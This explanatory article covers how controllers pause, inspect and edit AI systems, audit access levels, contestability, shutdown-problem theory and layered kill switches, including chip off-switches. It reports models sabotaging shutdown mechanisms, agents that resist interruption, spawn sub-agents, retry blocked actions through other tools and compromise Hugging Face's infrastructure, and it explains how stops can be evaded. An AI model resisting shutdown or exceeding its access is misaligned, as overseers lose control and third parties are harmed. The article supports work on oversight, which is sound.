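# Privileged access to AI systems: how controllers pause, inspect and edit them, and how affected people can contest the results

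## What is privileged access to an AI system?

Privileged access to an AI system is the ability to stop the system, read its internal states or change it, beyond what its ordinary interface allows. Someone who types questions into a chatbot has the ordinary interface and nothing else: text goes in and text comes out. The company that trained the model behind the chatbot can switch it off, record what happens inside it while it produces an answer, or alter it so that it answers differently tomorrow. A person or organisation with any of these powers is a controller. (The "data controller" of European data-protection law is something else, namely whoever decides why and how to process personal data, though one organisation may well be both.)

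These powers also affect people who do not hold them. Companies and public bodies use AI systems when they approve credit, sort patients by urgency or moderate online posts. An affected person is someone subject to such a decision, or someone harmed when a system they rely on is stopped or changed. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have someone review it and, if it is wrong, change it. Much of it depends on who can access which part of the system, as well as on the law.

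### The parts of a deployed system

Large language models, which produce text, rarely run on their users' own machines. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one company hosts the model and its customers' software sends requests to it through an application programming interface (API). The organisation that trains a model and holds its weights is the developer, and the one that puts the model to use, often without ever handling the weights, is the deployer.

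Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. A model has billions of them, stored in files, and they stay the same between requests until someone retrains or replaces the model. Normally only the developer of a hosted model can read or alter its weights, but some developers publish theirs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of at least partial openness. Anyone who downloads such a model's weights can do anything to that copy that the developer could.

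Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes while it processes an input. They stay in the chips' memory only briefly, and the next request may overwrite them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence that an investigator might want after an incident by how fast it disappears, with activations first and weights second to last. It describes recovering activations as largely aspirational unless someone set up the recording beforehand. Someone who still has the same weights and the exact input can run the case again and record the activations, but randomness in how the model picks its words may make the second run differ.

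The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's input, and the user usually cannot see or change it. Several parties may contribute to it. According to Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, developers set baseline rules, deployers add instructions for their own purpose, and users' saved preferences rank last. Users of consumer products can sometimes write their own "system prompt", but *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that it remains subject to higher-level instructions they can neither inspect nor modify. Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, and because they can rewrite them quickly, they often use them for hasty fixes. Zhou and colleagues note that the model receives the system prompt, the user's text and any retrieved documents as one sequence, with no enforcement point between them. The system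 prompt is therefore a weaker control than it looks, because it relies on the model's learned tendency to follow the ranking, which holds only most of the time.

A model that only returns text cannot pay anyone or delete anything. To let it take such actions, the deployer connects it to tools, which are programs that search a database, send a letter or make a payment, and gives those programs the credentials they need, such as keys and passwords. The deployer can normally withdraw the credentials it issued, which stops the model from acting through those tools without changing the model itself.

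Logs are the stored record of requests, replies and tool calls. The developer and the deployer may each keep their own logs, and may not see each other's. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the difficulty is often whether logs exist at all, since someone must first have turned logging on.

AI systems run on computing hardware, which may belong to a separate cloud provider. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes those who build, set up, host and use this infrastructure, and notes that an organisation can be its own host. A host can crudely stop a system by cutting the power. The serving software that Zhou and colleagues describe processes requests from many customers together, so a host that shuts it down to stop one customer's system also stops the others'.

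A customer's access depends on its contract. In a private deployment, which Zhou and colleagues say is common in finance, healthcare and government, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. A customer who buys from a reseller cannot verify which model produces the answers. Regulators normally start with only outside access and need legal powers or cooperation to get more. An affected person may not even have access to the ordinary interface, because the deployer's staff or software sends the request and the person receives only a letter.

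### Pausing, inspecting and editing

Privileged access to an AI system is the ability to pause, inspect and edit it. Pausing halts the system, temporarily or permanently. Inspecting means reading internal states that the interface does not show. Editing changes the system itself, so that it behaves differently from then on.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The same case can illustrate pausing, inspecting and editing. A hospital pauses the tool by taking it out of service after several missed bleeds and having radiologists read the scans unaided. The tool's developer inspects it by running a scan with a missed bleed through the model again and recording the internal activations, to find out whether any of them responded to the bleed. The developer edits it by retraining the weights on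 more scans of the kind it missed.

A radiologist who corrects an AI tool's report on one patient has not paused, inspected or edited the tool. Gaube and colleagues rightly count the correction as an intervention, since it may save the patient. But the tool is unchanged and will probably make the same mistake on the next similar scan. This matters to anyone contesting a decision, because they may get their result corrected while the system that produced the error stays in use unchanged.

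Gaube and colleagues also say that intervening requires both enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. A person can have one without the other. An overseer, meaning a person or body charged with watching a system and intervening, may well have that duty without any privileged access.

### Black-box, white-box and the levels between

Auditors classify access to a model by how much of its internals someone can see or change. Black-box access lets someone only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them read or change the weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes these terms from software testing and describes two levels between them. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities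 the model assigned to possible next words. "De facto" white-box access lets someone run any analysis on the model through a controlled channel but not copy the weights. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers material around the model, such as training data, source code and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative levels and outside-the-box access as separate.

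A person with black-box access can run test questions and try to provoke bad answers. Access to the model's word probabilities makes that search more efficient. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, examining the model's internal mechanisms, retraining it or computing gradients requires at least de facto white-box access. Gradients measure how a small change in the input or the weights would shift the output.

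Papers define these access levels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper also co-wrote, counts retraining a model on one's own examples as grey-box access and reserves white-box access for evaluators who can also choose the mathematical objective of the training. Dehghantanha and Homayoun differ more seriously, calling a deployer "grey-box" if it holds logs, prompts and tool records, even though it sees nothing inside the model. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, that deployer has black-box access plus some outside-the-box information. Saying only that an auditor had grey-box access is therefore not very informative.

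*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and shows the answers it would actually give. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that such queries are useful, but they object that nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, and that an outsider cannot study the system's parts separately. If a request is refused, for example, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a developer may update or retire a model without notice, so an outsider's tests may describe a different system from the one that caused the harm.

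These levels rank how much someone can read and change a system, but the ability to stop it does not depend on the level of access. An evaluator may be able to study every weight but unable to halt the version the public is using, while a deployer with only black-box access can immediately stop its own use of the model by disconnecting it.

### An invented example: a refused housing-benefit claim

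In an invented case, a city agency uses a hosted model to assess claims for housing benefit, which has a monthly income limit of 1,500. The agency's software sends the model each claimant's record and a system prompt that states the limit. One claimant is refused because their record shows an income of 1,700, which wrongly includes a one-off repayment of 600. Without the repayment, the claimant's income is 1,100, which is under the limit.

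| | Can see | Can stop | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (also hosts the model) | The weights; activations, if it records them; the text that the agency sends and the replies | The model for every customer, or the agency's account alone | The weights, its own baseline instructions, the version of the model on offer |
| Agency | The claimant's record, its own system prompt, the model's replies, any logs it keeps | Its own use of the model | Its system prompt, the tools and credentials it has set up, the record, the outcome |
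| Caseworker | The claimant's record and the model's assessment | This one claim, by putting it on hold | The income entry and the outcome of this claim, within the agency's rules |
| Claimant | The refusal letter and their own bank statements | Nothing | Nothing directly; they can send evidence and ask for a review |

The table describes what is technically possible. A contract may forbid the developer to look at what the agency sends, but the agency cannot enforce that on its own. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for hosted models and found no cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider that a customer could adopt without the provider's cooperation. The caseworker has no privileged access, because correcting one entry does not change the system.

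The model worked correctly in this case when it compared 1,700 with 1,500. The mistake is about what a payment was for, so the developer, who has the deepest access of anyone in the table, could study the activations at length without finding it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the general point that the source of a wrong decision sometimes lies outside the model's internal logic.

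Now suppose the record had been right, with 1,100 of income and a separate repayment of 600, but the model had added the two together. The claimant would get the same refusal, but to fix it, the agency would have to rewrite its system prompt or the developer would have to change the model, instead of anyone correcting the record. Other claimants with repayments would probably be getting wrong refusals too. An investigator could tell the two situations apart by reading the text the model received, which is in the agency's log if the agency kept one.

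It therefore makes little sense to treat the controller's powers and the claimant's remedies as separate subjects. The claimant knows that the 600 was a repayment, which decides the case, but cannot see where the error occurred. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) includes the values a system used about a person in the evidence that person needs to contest a decision. In the housing case, that value is the 1,700. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which compares disputes over automated decisions, adds the chance to compare one's treatment with similar cases and to test altered inputs. The claimant can do neither unless a controller gives access to its records or its system.

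The agency has a similar problem with the model's developer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces information under the EU's AI Act from the model's provider to the firm that builds software on it, then to the deployer, and finally to the person affected; the deployer's explanation depends on the information it receives. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) review work on accountability and conclude that no single actor has a complete view of such a system. If the model were at fault, the agency could report the wrong refusals and show its logs, but it would need the developer to find the cause.

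Even when a challenge succeeds, it is a controller, or someone working for one, who alters the record, instruction or model. The power to make these changes can also undermine a challenge still under way. If the developer replaces the model before the review, running the claim again tests a different model from the one that assessed it.

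## How does intervening from outside differ from acting within the system?

People act within a system when they give it an input, such as a message, a complaint or a reward, whose effect depends on how the system responds. For example, a benefit claimant who sends in a bank statement gives the agency's system another document to process. A developer who pauses, edits or replaces the model intervenes from outside, by stopping or changing the process that would have produced the response.

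When a user types "stop" into a chat, the model processes the word like any other and will probably comply. The deployer can instead close the account through which the model runs, which works regardless of how the model would have answered. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of halting AI systems, explains that this works because the programs that carry out a model's requests are conventional software, which stops when someone revokes its password or cuts its connection.

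The line between the two is not always sharp. A new system prompt is a text input to the model, but for people using the deployed system it is an edit, because it changes the standing instructions that apply to their requests. Rewards are also hard to classify. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. The score is an input to the learning process, which then changes the system. A user who clicks "thumbs down" on an answer supplies a score, but the developer decides whether to train on it.

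### Visibility, reversibility, scope and cooperation

A message to a model becomes part of the text it processes, and later replies can refer back to it. An edit to the weights changes the model's answers without adding anything to that text, and there may be no sign of the edit in the model's input or on the user's screen. The model computes nothing during a pause, so only the people waiting for an answer notice it.

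A user can usually remove a misleading message by starting a new conversation, if the system does not carry memories over. A controller can undo a pause by restarting the system, and can undo an edit by restoring the old weights if it kept a copy. None of these steps recovers a payment already sent or the month a claimant spent waiting for a paused system.

A message normally affects one conversation, while a change to a hosted model's weights affects everyone who uses that version. Controllers can sometimes limit a pause to certain users, but only if they can identify them. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, but the service was slightly different because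 Anthropic had first trained a filter against the method of bypassing its safeguards that the government had cited.

The most important difference is probably how much each kind of action depends on the system's cooperation. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of shutdown, represents a system's decision to obey separately from its actual shutdown, which includes the shutdown of any subagents (further AI processes working under it). A system could therefore obey and still leave a subagent running. A controller who cuts the power does not need the system to obey, provided the system cannot reach the controls. A model with broad credentials may be able to reach them. Some models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests, which Perez takes to show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

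Researchers have therefore asked how to build a system that has no incentive to interfere in the first place.

### Safely interruptible agents

Stopping a system that is still learning can change its behavior in unintended ways. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns 0. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody intended this or changed the reward for the task.

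The problem arises because the robot learns from the human's intervention as if it were part of the environment. Orseau and Armstrong instead model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, the rule that selects its action in each situation. A different policy, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff", selects the actions until the interruption ends. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy tends towards what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such a learner has no reason to avoid interruptions, or to seek them out when they lead somewhere rewarding.

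Replacing the policy solves only half of the problem, because the learner still updates its estimates on what happened while someone else's policy was in charge. Whether this distorts its behaviour depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each step, they revise the estimate towards the following totals, where the discount makes later rewards count for less:

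- Q-learning: reward received + discount × value of the best action available next
- Sarsa: reward received + discount × value of the action actually taken next

If the agent's next action is a forced standstill, Q-learning still updates its value estimate using the best action that was available, so the interruption does not lower the estimate. Sarsa uses the standstill instead, so its estimates become too low for places where interruptions happen.

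Orseau and Armstrong use a tiny artificial world to show how interruptions can change what an agent learns. The first route gives a reward of 1 at every step but passes through a place where interruptions occur, and an interrupted step there gives 0. The second route gives 0.9 per step and avoids that place. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, the first route is worth 2 in total and the second 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the first route's value falls below 1.75. The learning algorithm Sarsa then settles on the second route, and the agent avoids all further interruptions. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. After an interruption, it has to update with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the imposed one.

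These results apply to the long run and depend on certain conditions. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite world in which the learner can get from any situation to any other and keeps trying every action. To allow this exploration, the button must sometimes fail at first, with the probability that a press works rising gradually towards certainty. An operator watching a robot near a cliff might not accept that. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can be repaired as easily. Much of the reinforcement training of today's language models uses such methods, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to them. The guarantee also does not cover a stop announced in advance, where one would want the system to prepare for the interruption and leave its work in good order.

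### The Off-Switch Game

A safely interruptible learner disregards interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes nearly the opposite approach and has the system treat a press of the switch as information. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot has an action in mind. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or defer, announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch.

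In this invented example, the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The human knows which value is correct, but in the last row she makes the wrong choice one time in five, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's choice | Average result if the action is good (60%) | Average result if the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
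|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time | +8 | −4 | 3.2 |

Deferring helps because the human blocks the action when it would be worth −20. If she errs at a rate *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, which falls to zero at 3/7, or about 43%. Above that rate the robot does better by switching itself off. At 50% her choices are unrelated to whether the action is good, and deferring is worth −1.

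A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing from an off switch controlled by a human who never errs, because it gets 10 whether it acts or defers. If she errs 20% of the time, deferring yields only 8, and the robot does better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, a robot that thinks its action might be good or bad has a positive incentive to leave the switch working. They also prove that a robot with no doubt has reason to defer only if the human makes no mistakes.

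The fixed 20% error rate is cruder than their own analysis, in which the human makes more mistakes when less is at stake. Under their formula, with a moderate amount of noise (their parameter β set to 10), a human judging the same action errs in about 21% of cases overall, and deferring is worth about 3.4. If she erred at a flat 21%, deferring would be worth about 3.1. Deferring is worth more under their formula because she lets the −20 through less often than she blocks the +10.

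A robot with no idea what people want cannot propose anything useful, so more uncertainty is not always better. Nor should a robot always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The same reasoning would apply to adults whom a system rated as poor judges, rightly or wrongly, so the result depends partly on how well human overseers decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation of their game, in which the human is the robot's only source of information about the action. If the robot could find out in some other way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

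### The shutdown problem

The robot in the Off-Switch Game has the right goal and lacks only the details. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) does not assume that an agent will have the right goal, because developers may fail to build systems that always do what people want. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that these requirements conflict. In these theorems, the agent's "preferences" need only describe how it acts, whether or not it wants anything.

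The argument starts with an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. The chance of a press might be 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. Under some fairly mild conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will interfere, because doing so makes it more likely to stay on. An agent that prefers to be off will try to get the button pressed. It would therefore be better for the agent to have no preference either way.

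Thornley goes on to show that a useful agent would rarely lack a reason to interfere with the button. Imagine an agent that discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer. Its run may be short or long, and in either case it may find 0 to 5 facts, which makes 36 pairings of a short run with a long one. Suppose it considers a short run with 3 facts exactly as good as a long run with 3. Then it must prefer a long run with 4 facts to a short run with 3, and when those are the possible outcomes, it has a reason to keep the button unpressed. If its preferences are consistent and it can rank any two outcomes, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairings. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference and therefore a reason to interfere.

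An agent may interfere with its shutdown button even though doing so takes time and resources. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later, and Thornley proves that such an agent will in some cases also give up something now to influence whether the button is pressed later. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. Developers could try to train an aversion to tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the aversion was general and strong enough, given how poorly developers can predict what their systems will do.

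Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the theorem linking preferences to interference describes an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may do serious harm, and an agent that takes this into account may come to prefer being off. An agent that gives weight to people's wishes may also prefer to comply once told. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat what it has found but drops it on command.

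This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the theorems alone show that catastrophic systems would be hard to shut down. But it assumes that the agent gives weight to human wishes or warnings, much as the Off-Switch Game does. Thorstad holds that people who predict catastrophe have to argue that the agent won't do this, but they could answer that its builders ought to show that it will. The reply is also weaker for the period before a shutdown request arrives, when a patient agent might already act to block any such request.

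Thornley's later work drops the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. The agent would prefer 4 facts to 3 in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. In 2026 experiments that Thorstad describes, Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to behave this way. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently for whatever length of run they had, and to leave the length to chance. Thorstad objects that such agents pass up coins they could have collected. In one example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it by three and reach more coins. The trained agent extends it only some of the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring, which is a real loss when nobody wants the agent to stop. The loss is also hard to avoid with this approach, because a strong tendency to lengthen its own run would give an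 agent a reason to tamper with the button.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give obedience absolute priority over the agent's task. On an ordinary scale, a valuable enough task can outweigh any penalty for disobedience. If disobeying a stop command loses the agent 100 points, a task worth 101 makes disobedience the better choice, and a penalty of 1,000 only raises the threshold. Under absolute priority, the agent first compares its options by whether they obey, and considers the task only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first is the same. If the agent is told to stay on, staying on counts as obeying, so it continues its task.

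Within their model, this removes the conflict between obeying and being useful. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard for a real system to learn from preference data, the human comparisons between answers that developers use in training. They also require, as Perez points out, that the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state, in which the stopped system causes no further harm, including harm from the stop itself. Under a rule without exceptions, a crane would stop even with its load over someone's head. Such a rule also makes it essential to check who is giving the command. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

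### Rules for the model and controls outside it

A developer can also write rules for a model's conduct, such as allowing it to object to a pause but not to obstruct it. According to Thorstad, Soares and colleagues set out similar requirements in 2015. Their agent would tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, would not deceive or manipulate them, and would tend to repair its own safety measures if they broke. Allowing objections is sensible because a model might point out that a pause would leave a transfer half finished. The controller can consider the objection and still go ahead.

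However, such rules still act within the system, like the designs discussed by Thornley and by Benavoli and colleagues, because they all depend on how the system responds. Perez notes that an instruction, "however firmly phrased", is only one of the inputs that shape the model's response. A stop rule in the system prompt therefore does not get the absolute priority that Benavoli and colleagues call for. Perez concludes that a stop has to rest on controls that the system cannot alter, disable or get around. For example, an agency that lets a model issue payments would keep the power to revoke the model's payment credentials in an account that the model cannot reach. The model's willingness to comply would still be useful in case someone had configured that account wrongly.

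## How is a running AI system stopped, and how often does that happen?

A deployed AI system rarely has a single off switch, because the model's host, the deployer and the outside services that the system acts on can each stop only their own part. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the possible stops into levels, from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. Each level has an "intervention owner", who is technically able to stop the system there and may be neither its developer nor its owner.

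The table combines their approach with Perez's list of six places where someone can halt an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The times are rough estimates, measured from when the right person decides to act.

| Layer | Who can act | How fast | What else stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | The user or the deployer | Seconds | Nothing | Other sessions, and requests already sent to tools |
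| Tools and credentials | The deployer, or the service that accepts the credential | Seconds, or whenever the credential expires | Any other program that uses the same credential | The model, which may try another tool |
| User account | The deployer or the model's host | Minutes | Everything else the customer runs through that account | The same customer under another account |
| Model service | The model's host | Minutes to hours | Every other customer's use of that model | The deployer's program, and any downloaded copies of the model |
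| Network | A network operator, a cloud provider, or the organisation under attack | Minutes, once someone knows what to block | Other traffic to or from the blocked addresses | Work that needs no connection, or that finds another route |
| Chips | The cloud provider or data-centre operator | Minutes | Every other job on those chips | Copies on other chips |
| Data centre | Its operator or the electricity supplier | Minutes | Every customer in the building | Anything the system has already set in motion elsewhere |

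### What each layer can and cannot stop

The narrowest way to stop a running AI system is to end one session, preferably by closing the connection, because asking the model to stop is less reliable. Perez describes experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish their task. Most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

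A deployer can stop one kind of action at the tool layer and leave the rest of the system running. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends a checkpoint between the model and its tools, where software decides on each request. An agency with such a checkpoint could refuse all payments while still letting the model read claims. Without one, the agency may have given the agent a broad credential at the start and would have to revoke all of it. Even that may not stop the agent. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent can start sub-agents with their own credentials, and Perez adds that the program may retry a blocked request or send it through a different tool. Some services also accept a credential until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked.

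Companies already sell tools that stop an AI agent by blocking the credentials it needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one called Agent Kill Switch. Its vendor claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

Suspending an account is cruder, since it stops everything the customer does through it. Cloud providers can also suspend customers who rent computing power. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main weaknesses of this method are that customers can move to a provider in a less regulated country and that it does not affect anyone who owns the hardware.

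A host can withdraw a model quickly. According to a news report cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its model in June 2026. But withdrawing a model doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded, and the deployer's program may still be carrying out earlier instructions.

Stops at the network and hardware layers can be narrow or broad. For example, Feldgoise and colleagues describe blocking one internet address or many, and disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists limiting the connections between chips, which would especially hamper large training runs. Perez warns that cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

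Feldgoise and colleagues advise using the least disruptive stop that will end the incident. If a customer misuses a commercial model, the host can block that customer's access. An agent that has escaped from its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops at once and more coordination. Before ordering a stop, an official would need to know where the incident is coming from, who controls the right switch, how to reach them and how to check that the stop worked.

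### Hard stops, soft stops and safe states

Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and all its authorisations, from soft stops, which remove some of its permissions or tools. Machinery standards similarly distinguish cutting a machine's power at once from bringing it to a controlled halt before cutting power. The controlled halt is often safer. In a chemical plant, for example, the running process keeps heat and pressure within safe limits, so an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown sequence in advance and use automatic equipment to bring the plant to a safe state.

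Attackers can also target the equipment that performs the stop. In 2017, as Perez recounts, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

A safe state is harder to define for an AI agent, because its unfinished work may be spread across many other systems. Suppose the housing-benefit agency from the earlier example lets its system update awards and send payments. At 5 pm, staff notice that the system is getting some awards wrong. By then it has sent 200 payments to the bank for overnight settlement, and for 30 other claimants it has cancelled the old award but not yet entered the new one.

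If the agency revokes every credential at once, the system can do no more damage, but the bank will still make the 200 payments and the 30 claimants will have no award. A soft stop would block new claims and let the system finish those 30 first, which is better only if the fault doesn't affect the new awards. The safest course is probably to revoke the credentials, ask the bank to hold the payments, and have caseworkers handle the 30 claims by hand. This requires caseworkers who still know how to assess a claim, and a record of exactly what the system did.

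### Rollback and irreversible actions

After a stop, a controller may want to roll the system back by restoring an earlier version of its software or data. For example, the agency can restore its database from a backup. Perez points to a 2022 Microsoft standard that requires developers to describe their rollback plan and state how long a rollback takes to reach every place the software runs.

Rollback can restore only what the controller holds. It cannot unsend an email, and unwinding a completed trade is slow, expensive and often incomplete. An outage caused by an agent may also keep doing damage after the agent is stopped. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover.

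Perez therefore proposes limiting what an agent can do irreversibly. To give someone time to intervene, a bank could hold large transfers for a set period before settling them, a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable, and an email system could delay sending. Perez would require a delay only where the possible harm justifies waiting, because some actions, such as sending an emergency alert, are dangerous to delay. He also recommends keeping copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them.

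Stopping earlier also leaves less to undo. Many agents go wrong gradually, through steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That is enough time for an automatic stop, but a person may be too slow if the agent takes several steps a second.

### Off-switches inside chips

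Unplugging a chip requires knowing where it is. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a switch that would also work on stolen or smuggled chips. An "off" signal cannot reach a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, so Petrie's chips would have a deadman's switch, which would stop them unless they kept receiving permission to run.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block would control some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. Permission would work as follows:

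1. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to an authoriser, which might be a regulator.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns the signature as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the operation it controls.

The random number changes each time, so an owner cannot reuse an old licence. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion transistors. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie designed the scheme mainly to resist a private group with a billion dollars that wants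 to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A government with physical access to the chips would be harder to resist.

Anyone who stole the authoriser's keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests keeping several backups and requiring multiple parties to cooperate to use a key. He also recommends licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down legitimate users' chips.

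Long licences make the switch slow, because an authoriser who refuses to renew one has to wait until the chip uses up its current allowance, which could take days. The switch might therefore stop a months-long training run on stolen chips, but it is poorly suited to stopping an agent that is already doing damage. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts whatever it is computing without first bringing the system to a safe state.

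*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes off-switches built into hardware as largely theoretical, and quotes Petrie's warning that new chips take years to design and even longer to displace older ones. Petrie's earlier proposal used firmware, the low-level software already on the chip, which would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat by tampering with the chip. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed licensed chips in 2024. CNAS acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need hardening, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. Whoever controls such a mechanism could also misuse it. CNAS (2024) recalls the Clipper chip, a security device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data.

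### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face's security team, working with its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

Perez writes that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later, apparently counting from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. It says the company identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, and then moved to contain them.

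Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not halt the agents, and OpenAI, which could have halted them at any time, did not know that it needed to. As this case illustrates, the times in the table are optimistic because finding out whose system is responsible can take days, even if stopping it takes minutes.

### Can several partial stops replace a single switch?

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because halting an agent at one point leaves other parts of its activity running. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a related "many hands" problem, in which several firms develop and deploy an agent and none is clearly responsible for it.

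The objection is correct about a single switch, but partial stops can be combined. In the benefit example, the agency can revoke the credentials, the bank can hold the payments, the cloud provider can shut down the program and the developer can suspend the account. Any one of these steps leaves something running, but all four together leave very little. Perez himself recommends that everyone who controls part of a system keep the ability to stop it and follow a plan agreed before deployment.

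The sequence of stops also matters, because if the developer suspends the account first, the program may carry on with instructions it has already received. Someone also has to confirm that each stop has taken effect, and each additional organisation that can order a stop is one more that an impostor could imitate.

Voluntary cooperation may not be enough to sustain such an arrangement. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant later said that the group could not force its members to do anything because they would have left.

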